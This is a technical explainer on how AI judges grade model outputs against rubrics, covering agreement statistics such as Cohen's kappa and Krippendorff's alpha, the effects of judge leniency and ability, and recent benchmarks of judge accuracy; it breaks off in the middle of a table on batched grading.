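# Detailed rubrics and the disagreement between AI judges of different ability

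## How AI judges grade with rubrics and how their agreement is measured

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers use AI judges when a program cannot check the answer, as with medical advice or a research summary, and human graders would cost too much. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give the judge a rubric, which is a list of requirements, or criteria, for one task. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The graded model's benchmark score is the share of criteria the judge marked as met across all its answers, often with more weight on the most important criteria.

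*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 41,180 physician-written criteria. The study's own coders had no clinical expertise, so GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had earlier compared with physicians, did all the grading. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Another judge would probably have produced a different percentage, because judges differ in ability and give different verdicts on the same answers.

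Benchmark designers usually try to reduce disagreement between AI judges by grading in finer detail and having each judge reason before giving a verdict. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score needs to know how much disagreement remains, and whether agreement between judges is a reason to trust the score.

### One answer, five criteria

In an invented example, a user has dropped a phone in the sink and asks what to do. The model under test replies: "Turn the phone off straight away and wipe it dry. Leave it somewhere airy overnight and don't plug anything in before morning. Skip the hair dryer, the heat can damage the seals." Two judges grade this reply against the same rubric.

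| Criterion | Points | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to switch the phone off | +5 | met | met |
| Warns against charging the phone while it is wet | +4 | met | unmet |
| Says to wait at least 24 hours before switching it on | +3 | unmet | unmet |
| Stays under 60 words | +2 | met | met |
| Recommends drying the phone with a hair dryer or in an oven | −6 | unmet | unmet |

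The judges disagree on the second criterion because the reply says not to plug anything in, which would include a charger, but doesn't mention charging. Judge A accepts the paraphrase and judge B does not.

The grading prompt for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how a judge reaches such verdicts. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints it. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation followed by true or false. This is separate grading, with one call per criterion; in batched grading, the judge decides several criteria in one call. The prompt includes rules for some ambiguous cases. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the answer need not contain every one. If a criterion has negative points, the judge reports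 whether the fault is present, so "unmet" in the last row above means the model avoided the fault. These rules don't settle whether "don't plug anything in" counts as a warning about charging.

HealthBench adds up the points of the met criteria and divides by the total of the positive points, which is 14 here. Judge A awards 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 points, for a score of 0.79, and judge B awards 7, for a score of 0.50. Their disagreement on one criterion therefore changes the score for this task by 0.29. If the reply had recommended the hair dryer, both judges would have subtracted 6 points. A single answer can score below zero, but HealthBench limits the average over all tasks to between 0 and 1.

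Rubric writers try to prevent this kind of disagreement. The prompt for generating medical rubrics in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) specifies that each criterion should call for a clear yes or no, measure exactly one thing, not overlap with the others, and fit the particular conversation. The charging criterion meets all four requirements, but the judges still disagree about it.

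### From school essays to expert-written rubrics

Grading with rubrics comes from education, and *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes its terms from that literature. A grader using a holistic rubric weighs everything at once and gives one mark, such as for the quality of an essay, while a grader using an analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each aspect, such as organization or fluency. One well-known collection of student essays used in automatic essay scoring has holistic marks, and a later companion added analytic ones.

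Benchmarks for instruction-following carried the analytic approach over to language models. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with a customer number, and then a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions, among them whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. A single review that runs to two sentences makes the answer to the latter "no". The benchmark score is the number of "yes" answers over all instructions divided by the number of questions:

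score = Σ rᵢⱼ / Σ mᵢ

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the model's output meets criterion j of instruction i and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the number of criteria for instruction i. This pools all criteria, so an instruction with eight criteria counts four times as much as an instruction with two. HealthBench instead averages over conversations, so each conversation counts the same.

Qin and colleagues had three experts grade outputs for 50 of the instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. They measured how well the experts agreed on which of two models had done better on an instruction. Agreement was 0.28 with the marks and 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gain may come from the order, because the experts had already read every output once before they answered the questions. GPT-4, answering the same questions,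 matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It cost $19.40, against an estimated $1,416 for the experts. That difference in cost largely explains why AI judges took over the work.

HealthBench then replaced general-purpose instructions with separate criteria from physicians for each of its 5,000 health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) groups it with PaperBench and MultiChallenge, which also score complex model behaviour against structured criteria. Flathers and colleagues note that by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reporting HealthBench results in the documents that accompany new models.

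### Checking a judge against reference labels

Testers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they take as correct, usually because human annotators gave them. Suppose annotators have labelled 100 criteria and a judge has then graded the same 100.

| | Judge marks met | Judge marks unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: met | 72 | 8 | 80 |
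| Reference label: unmet | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks met, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks unmet, here only 8 of 20, or 40%, so the judge wrongly marks the other 12 as met.

Plain accuracy hides that, because the judge is right on 72 + 8 = 80 criteria, and so is a script that marks every criterion as met. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, tells them apart. The judge gets (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%. The script has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so it gets 50%, the same as coin-flipping would score on average.

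The benchmark score hides the errors as well. The judge reports that 84% of the criteria are met, and the true figure is 80%. Twenty verdicts are wrong, but 12 of them err upwards and 8 downwards, so most of the damage cancels out. In general, if a share p of the criteria is truly met, then

share marked met = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If the same judge grades a weaker model that truly meets only half its criteria, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it reports 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. A true difference of 30 points between the two models (80% against 50%) shrinks to 9 (84% against 75%). The reported difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.3 here. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, this multiplier is zero and the judge cannot separate any two models.

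### Agreement beyond chance

Reference labels are expensive, so often a judge can only be compared with a second judge. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which the two give the same verdict. But when both judges mark most criteria as met, raw agreement can be high by chance. If two judges each mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, they would be expected to agree on 82 even if their verdicts were independent, so agreement on 84 is only slightly better than chance.

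| | Judge B: met | Judge B: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge A: unmet | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both judges had handed out their verdicts at random, keeping only their 90% marking rate, they would both have said "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and both "unmet" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges have covered:

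κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The table shows why this one is so low. Each judge found ten failures, and they have only two in common. If the judges had each marked 50 criteria as met and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

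Kappa drops steeply when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if the judges seldom disagree. Flathers and colleagues faced this problem when three clinicians checked which preselected conversations concerned mental health. Most did, so the team reported another chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC1. With two possible verdicts, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share marked met. For the two judges above, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.80, whereas kappa was 0.11 on the same verdicts. The lower figure seems more useful for comparing models, since models differ in the criteria they fail and these judges mostly do not find the same failures. But it depends on the 18 criteria that at least one judge marked unmet, so a few changed verdicts would change it considerably.

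With three or more judges, kappa gives a separate value for every pair. Krippendorff's alpha gives one value for the whole group:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of verdict pairs on the same criterion that differ, and Dₑ is the share that would differ if all the verdicts were shuffled across criteria and judges. Alpha also works on graded scales, where it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5, and it can be computed when some verdicts are missing. For two judges and met/unmet verdicts, it is close to kappa. In the example, Dₒ is 0.16 and Dₑ is about 0.18, which makes alpha 0.12.

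### How large the gap is in practice

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas ran from 0.38 to 0.51. The experts had picked the better of two answers or declared a tie in each of 2,391 comparisons. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa (0.51) and 85% raw agreement.

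Norman and colleagues attribute the gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement of about one third, since there are three possible labels. But chance agreement explains only part of the gap. With 85% raw agreement, kappa is 0.77 if chance agreement is one third, and still 0.70 if it is one half. By the formula alone, the gap for the 21 judges should be between 8 and 21 points. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because raw agreement excludes all comparisons that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The labels are also preferences between two answers, not verdicts on criteria. Raw agreement still makes a judge look better than it is, but the figure of 34 to 41 points does not carry over to rubric grading.

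Two other benchmarks in the same study gave smaller average gaps, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct, and on this benchmark kappa separates the judges more widely than raw agreement does. Claude Opus 4.6 has 96% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.88, while Llama 3.3 70B has 66% and 0.28. The standard way of loading RewardBench for this kind of test puts the better answer first in every pair, so all reference labels are identical. Kappa is then exactly zero for every judge, good or bad, because observed and chance agreement are equal. Norman and colleagues had to randomize the order before kappa was informative.

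They also used alpha to compare each judge with its own repeat runs. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, which is close to perfect. Yet its verdict changed in 19% of the comparisons when they swapped the order of the two answers, so its near-perfect consistency did not stop it from being influenced by something unrelated to quality.

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides an example closer to rubric grading. It tests whether an assistant asks a user about missing or contradictory details before writing the specification for a scientific computation. To check the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expert graded 80 of the conversations by the same rubric. One criterion, memory consistency, requires that the assistant never contradict what the user said earlier. The judge and the expert agreed on this criterion in 83.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.20 and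 a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.46. By the kappa formula, chance agreement was therefore about 80%.

On another criterion, which requires the assistant to raise every planted problem with the user and then resolve it, the judge and the expert agreed in only 71.2% of cases, but kappa was 0.47. The judge therefore looks more reliable on memory consistency by raw agreement, but less reliable by kappa. Both results depend on one expert's labels, and Somasekharan and colleagues did not measure how well a second expert would have agreed.

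Disagreements between judges can change a benchmark's published scores. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research systems on 931 weighted criteria, with a separate call for each verdict. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash scored Grok3 DeepSearch 4 points higher, Gemini DeepResearch 12 points higher and OpenAI DeepResearch 15 points higher (0.77 instead of 0.62). Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI DeepResearch was statistically significant under only one of the judges. This comparison included no human verdicts on the same criteria, so Gemini 3 Flash may have recognized more correct content or let more failures through.

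## What separates a strong judge from a weak one

In the comparison of AI research systems above, Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI DeepResearch 15 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference like that can come from a capability gap, where one judge is better at telling met criteria from unmet ones. It can also come from leniency, where both judges are equally good at this but one marks more borderline criteria as met. Part of it may be noise, because a judge that grades the same answer twice doesn't always return the same verdict.

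### Ability, leniency and noise

A judge's ability and leniency affect a benchmark score differently. The last column shows the scores three judges would give a model that truly meets 65% of its criteria, calculated with the formula for the share of criteria marked met.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | 80% | 69% |
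| Strict | 70% | 90% | 80% | 49% |
| Weaker | 80% | 63% | 71.5% | 65% |

The lenient and strict judges have the same balanced accuracy, but their scores for the same answers are 20 points apart. The weaker judge's score happens to match the true one because its errors cancel out.

Rearranging the formula separates the two effects. With q for the expected benchmark score, π for the true share of met criteria, s for sensitivity and c for specificity:

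q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c) = (s + c − 1)π + (1 − c)

The factor s + c − 1 is 0.6 for both the lenient and the strict judge, so each would shrink a true difference of 20 points between two models to 12. The two judges' scores would be 20 points apart for every model. The weaker judge, with a factor of 0.43, would shrink the same true difference to about 9 points. As long as each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from model to model, a difference in leniency shifts all models' scores by the same amount, while a difference in capability makes the models harder to tell apart for the weaker judge.

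However, balanced accuracy depends on a judge's strictness as well as its ability. Suppose a judge computes an internal score for how well an answer meets a criterion, and marks the criterion as met if the score is above a threshold. If the scores for met and unmet criteria follow two bell curves of equal width, the lenient judge in the table could reach a balanced accuracy of 82% with a threshold halfway between the two peaks, but only 65% with a threshold so low that it accepted 99% of the met criteria. A low balanced accuracy can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which a different prompt might fix.

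Strong models differ noticeably in how leniently they judge. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn instructions with many constraints, three judges graded the same saved answers from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap of about 7 points between the most and least lenient judges is almost four times the 1.8-point gap between two of the graded models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, which is close to the constant shift that the formula predicts for leniency. We can't tell from pass rates alone which judge was most accurate.

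*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated three effects on essay marks: a judge's ability to tell better essays from worse ones, its bias towards high or low marks, and random noise. Twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so they were similarly good at telling better essays from worse ones. Yet the harshest and the most generous judge were 219 points apart. Averaging the repeated marks reduced noise but did not bring them up to human accuracy, because it left each judge's bias in place.

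A judge's met/unmet verdicts can vary little from run to run. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four judges with expert labels on more than 3,400 verdicts. The best judge was GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts were consistent on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

### Criteria that judges dispute

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well judges decide whether an answer meets a single criterion. The benchmark has 3,486 tasks, each with an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion. The instructions and criteria come from six existing benchmarks, and nine open models wrote the answers. The starting pool of 20,685 criteria was too large to label by hand, so AI judges produced the labels in three stages.

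In the first stage, four judges (DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each graded all the criteria for an answer in one call. Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which the four agreed. The same judges then graded each remaining criterion in a separate call and explained their verdicts. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the Easy set (2,034 tasks) with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four explanations and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues put the criterion in the Hard set (1,452 tasks) if o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed, and discarded it if they didn't.

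The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of the judges they then tested. Only four judges took both sets.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.79% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.18% | |
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.65% |
| GPT-4.1 | | 63.08% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.28% |
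| DeepSeek-R1 | | 73.55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.04% |
| o3 | | 84.81% |

On the Easy set, small models score far below the better ones, which are close together. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b score about the same there but are 12 points apart on the Hard set, so a test made of easy criteria would have hidden most of the gap between them. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as a judge, scores only 6 points above chance on the Hard set.

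The gap also depends on the type of criterion. Pan and colleagues reported plain accuracy for each type. On criteria about the order of elements, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. On criteria about style and tone, the figures were 87.0% and 79.0%. Checking the order of a list takes several exact steps, and gpt-oss-120b, unlike GPT-4o, is trained to reason at length before it answers. That may explain why its lead is largest on criteria about order.

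The Hard scores need some care because Pan and colleagues chose criteria on which the four labelling judges disagreed. When four judges disagree on a met/unmet verdict, at least one is wrong, so the four could not have averaged above 75% accuracy on the Hard set when they graded it, however good they are on ordinary criteria. Judges outside this group face no such limit, so comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.1 on these scores would be unfair. But GPT-4o, which was not one of the four, scored just as low.

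The score for o3 has the opposite problem, because o3 helped to make the Hard labels and agreed with every one. That agreement does not guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek-R1 also agreed with every label and reached only 73.55% when it had to decide without the other judges' explanations. But o3 leads Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in the labelling, by less than 2 points, which is weak evidence that o3 is the better judge.

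Some of the labels are also wrong. Two human annotators checked 160 of them, drawn from both sets, and matched 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.70. In a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. Suppose 15% of the Hard labels are wrong, met and unmet criteria are about equally common, and the wrong labels are unrelated to a judge's own errors. Then

measured accuracy = 50% + 0.7 × (true accuracy − 50%)

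GPT-4o's true balanced accuracy would be about 59% and gpt-oss-120b's about 87%, so random label errors would make the gap between these two judges look smaller than it is. The same correction would put o3 at nearly 100%, which is hard to believe because o3 matched human labels on only 79.9% of disputed cases in an earlier pilot. More likely, o3 makes some of the same mistakes that are in the labels.

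The 20-point gap between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b is good evidence that judges differ in ability, since neither model helped make the labels. Even the Easy set contains only criteria on which four strong judges had disagreed at least once, so the result does not mean that GPT-4o gets 44% of verdicts wrong on an ordinary benchmark.

### Long reports and longer coding sessions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels throughout. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, released in June 2026, has 2,458 verdict tasks. In 1,615 of them, the judge reads a research report. These reports average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the other 843, the judge reads the full record, or trajectory, of an AI agent working on a software project, including the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. These records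 average 49,400 tokens.

Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Hired annotators and an internal team then labelled every remaining criterion independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues rechecked each disagreement against the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

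They tested 18 judges with separate grading. The overall score is the balanced accuracy averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
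| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the human reference, and 17 of the 18 judges are within about 9 points of each other. Only Llama 3.1 8B is close to chance. On coding trajectories, the same 17 judges are spread over almost 19 points. Qwen3.5-9B is 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on reports and 18 points behind on trajectories. Tested only on reports, Qwen3.5-9B would have looked like a cheap replacement for GPT-5.4.

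Length is a plausible reason for the wider spread between judges on trajectories. A criterion about tool use may require the judge to find and check every relevant call in a long session, including failed attempts and later repairs. But trajectories and reports also differ in subject matter and in the share of criteria met (83% for trajectories and 39% for reports). RuVerBench does not vary length on its own, so its results don't establish how much of the wider spread comes from length.

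The human reference is also less reliable than it looks. It averages the two annotation groups' scores against the final labels. On coding trajectories, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal team 86.2, so GPT-5.4 did better than one group and worse than the other. Both human scores are slightly inflated because, wherever the two groups agreed, their shared verdict became the final label.

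Small differences in score between judges mean little. When Peng and colleagues repeated the coding test with six of the judges, the standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.25 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 1.08 for Qwen3.5-27B. These deviations are small next to the 19-point spread in scores, but large enough to swap some adjacent judges in the ranking. Judges with similar scores aren't interchangeable either, because the leading ones mostly err on different criteria.

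### Weaker judges and prompt wording

Peng and colleagues also tested six judges with two versions of the grading prompt on a fixed 20% of the tasks, and concluded that weaker judges are more sensitive to how the prompt is worded. The flexible version instructed judges to accept equivalent wording, and the strict version instructed them to mark a criterion as met only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. The table shows the change in overall score on coding trajectories, with the strongest judge at the top.

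| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The two weakest judges show the largest changes on average. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, comes next, and its score dropped by 9 points under the strict prompt. There is no such pattern on research reports, where Qwen3.5-27B changed least. The sample is also small. If the subset has the same mix of labels as the full benchmark, only about 29 of its 169 coding criteria are unmet, and about three of those concern planning. Because the overall score gives each category equal weight, one changed verdict on an unmet planning criterion would move that score by about 4 points. The finding is plausible for the two weakest judges, but six judges and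 about 29 unmet criteria are too few to establish it as a general rule.

The direction of the changes may matter more than their size. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B both scored higher with stricter instructions and lower with looser ones, as one would expect if they accept too much by default. If Qwen3.5-27B also gained 11.8 points on the full benchmark, its score would rise from 74.0 to about 86, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Part of the apparent capability gap on coding trajectories may therefore be due to leniency.

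### Does general ability predict judging ability?

If general ability predicted judging ability, a benchmark designer could use the most capable model available and skip testing the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that it does. The paper covers decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and write no text. Across 12 models, scores on a general leaderboard without any judging tasks correlated at 0.96 with average accuracy on three judging benchmarks, and at 0.93 with accuracy when the models judged by checklist. The very small models at the bottom of RubricEval and RuVerBench are also consistent with this pattern.

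Among larger models the link is much weaker. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Judges and annotators saw a reference answer and rated each answer as wrong, partly right or right. Three annotators rated every answer, and the average kappa between them was 0.80.

| Judge | Average kappa with the annotators |
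|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

Two older open models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, judge better than GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat, which are stronger at most other tasks. Within the Llama 3.1 family, increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters improves judging, but increasing it to 405 billion brings no further improvement. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not determine how well it judges, and suggest that its training does.

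Kappa also falls when a judge is stricter or more lenient than the annotators, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o ranks only 29th by correlation, which ignores a constant shift in the marks. A more serious problem is that Mixtral 8x22B and three Llama models wrote the answers, so the top-ranked judge was partly grading its own work. But Gemma 3 27B, which wrote none of them, did equally well.

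Newer models give a similar result on individual criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared each of three cheap judges with a more expensive model from the same company, using human labels for about 800 criteria on chemistry answers (RiceChem) and about 400 from HealthBench. The table gives plain accuracy, with the cheaper model of each pair first.

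| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.7% | 77.3% |

The more expensive model scored at most 1.6 points higher than the cheaper one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Of the three cheap judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best on HealthBench and the worst on RiceChem. Jev, a decision model that cost a small fraction of what any of the six judges cost to run, scored 81.0% on RiceChem, higher than all of them.

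Price is only a rough guide to ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about half a year older than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and DeepSeek reports tests in which V4.1 Flash outperformed V4 Pro. Rao and Callison-Burch also left out the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol. Their results show that a company's more expensive models aren't reliably better judges, but the strongest models might still do better.

A judge seems to need less ability when the rubric already supplies the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had cheap and frontier judges grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams, using rubrics that included the official answer wherever the examiners had published one. The six cheap judges gave nearly identical scores, with the choice of judge accounting for only 0.2% of the variation, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 offered no measurable advantage. Lin then removed parts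 of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria made no difference as long as the official answer stayed. Without the official answer, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63 (where 1 is perfect), scores rose, and the judges' reasoning effort began to matter. No human graded these answers, so the study shows when judges of different ability agree, but not how often they are right.

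Lin's result would explain why the ranking in Judge's Verdict is so weakly related to general ability, since every judge there had a reference answer to compare with. But on RuVerBench's coding trajectories, the judge has to find the evidence itself, and the stronger models do better.

Missing knowledge can have the same effect as a missing reference answer. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether user requests were safe when the requests contained slang or references to events too recent for most of the models to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 scores by 0.06 on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge flags with the share of flagged requests that are actually unsafe. With the explanations, Command A and Llama 70B performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude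 Sonnet 4.5. Explanations did not consistently help on a second set of requests, in four other languages, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. A more detailed rubric can therefore make up for knowledge that a weaker judge lacks, but it is unlikely to help as much when the judge has to search a 49,000-token trajectory for the evidence.

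## What finer-grained grading changes

Benchmark designers use "finer-grained" for two different changes. One is grading each criterion in a separate call instead of in a batch, which leaves the criteria unchanged. The other is decomposition, which replaces a broad judgment, such as the quality of an essay, with narrower criteria. Decomposition changes what the judge decides and requires combining the verdicts into one score.

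A benchmark can use decomposition without separate calls, or separate calls without decomposition. InFoBench, for example, decomposes grading into yes/no questions, which a judge can answer in one call or in eight. Separate calls usually make verdicts more accurate, although the newest judges seem to gain less from them. The evidence that decomposition helps is weaker. In several tests, a judge that gave one overall mark came closer to the experts' marks than a judge that worked through a list.

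### The same criteria, one call each

Pan and colleagues compared batched and separate grading on a sample of RubricEval, their set of disputed criteria. Two judges graded the same criteria with each method, once giving only verdicts and once giving reasons first. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Reasons first? | Batched | Separate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 60.95% | 68.95% | +8.0 |
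| GPT-4.1 | no | 63.40% | 75.47% | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 69.90% | 77.38% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 70.44% | 82.17% | +11.7 |

A benchmark designer should expect a smaller gain than this, because RubricEval's Easy set consists of criteria on which separate calls had already resolved a disagreement among the four labelling judges, one of which was GPT-4.1.

When the judges gave no reasons, separate calls raised accuracy on Easy criteria by 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 17 for GPT-4.1, but only by about 2 and 5 on Hard criteria, where the four judges had disagreed both ways. The Hard set is the fairer test, but both judges stayed close to chance there (49% to 56%), so there was little accuracy to gain or lose. When they did give reasons, separate calls raised accuracy on the Hard set by 5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4 for GPT-4.1.

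Both judges can become more accurate without the gap between them narrowing. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 led Qwen2.5-32B by 2.5 points in batched calls and by 6.5 in separate ones. GPT-4.1 helped with the labelling, which could explain the wider lead, but the result is a reason not to assume that finer grading closes a capability gap.

The gain depended heavily on the type of instruction. When GPT-4.1 gave reasons, separate calls added 26 points on multi-turn conversations and 2 on system instructions, which set rules for a whole conversation. For Qwen2.5-32B, they added 16 and 0.4. Rubric length can't explain this difference, because the benchmarks that supplied these criteria average 4.5 criteria per multi-turn instruction and 4.9 per system instruction. Perhaps multi-turn criteria are harder to judge in a single call because the judge has to find a different part of the conversation for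 each one.

Huynh and colleagues made a similar comparison with labels from human experts, who had no part in choosing between batched and separate calls. They used InFoBench's 50 expert-graded instructions, each with answers from five models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer using yes/no questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each judge gave to "yes". They then measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the judge and the experts put pairs of items in the same order. A tau of 1 means that they always do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

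GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 in batched calls and 0.464 in separate ones. Llama's results were almost the same, at 0.166 and 0.445. Separate calls also increased agreement between the two judges, from a tau of 0.19 to 0.67.

The advantage was much smaller on school essays. Huynh and colleagues had both judges mark 13 combinations of essay task and trait, such as the organization of an argumentative essay. Separate calls were significantly better on 11 of the 13 for Llama. For GPT-4o, they were significantly better on six and significantly worse on four, and no difference exceeded 0.05.

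### Long trajectories and newer judges

Peng and colleagues varied the number of criteria per call on the same 20% of RuVerBench they used for their prompt test. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed, with changes in the overall score ranging from −6.5 to +2.3 points. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better at every batch size than with separate grading. On coding trajectories, all six judges lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. The table gives the change in points for four of them, compared with separate grading.

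| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
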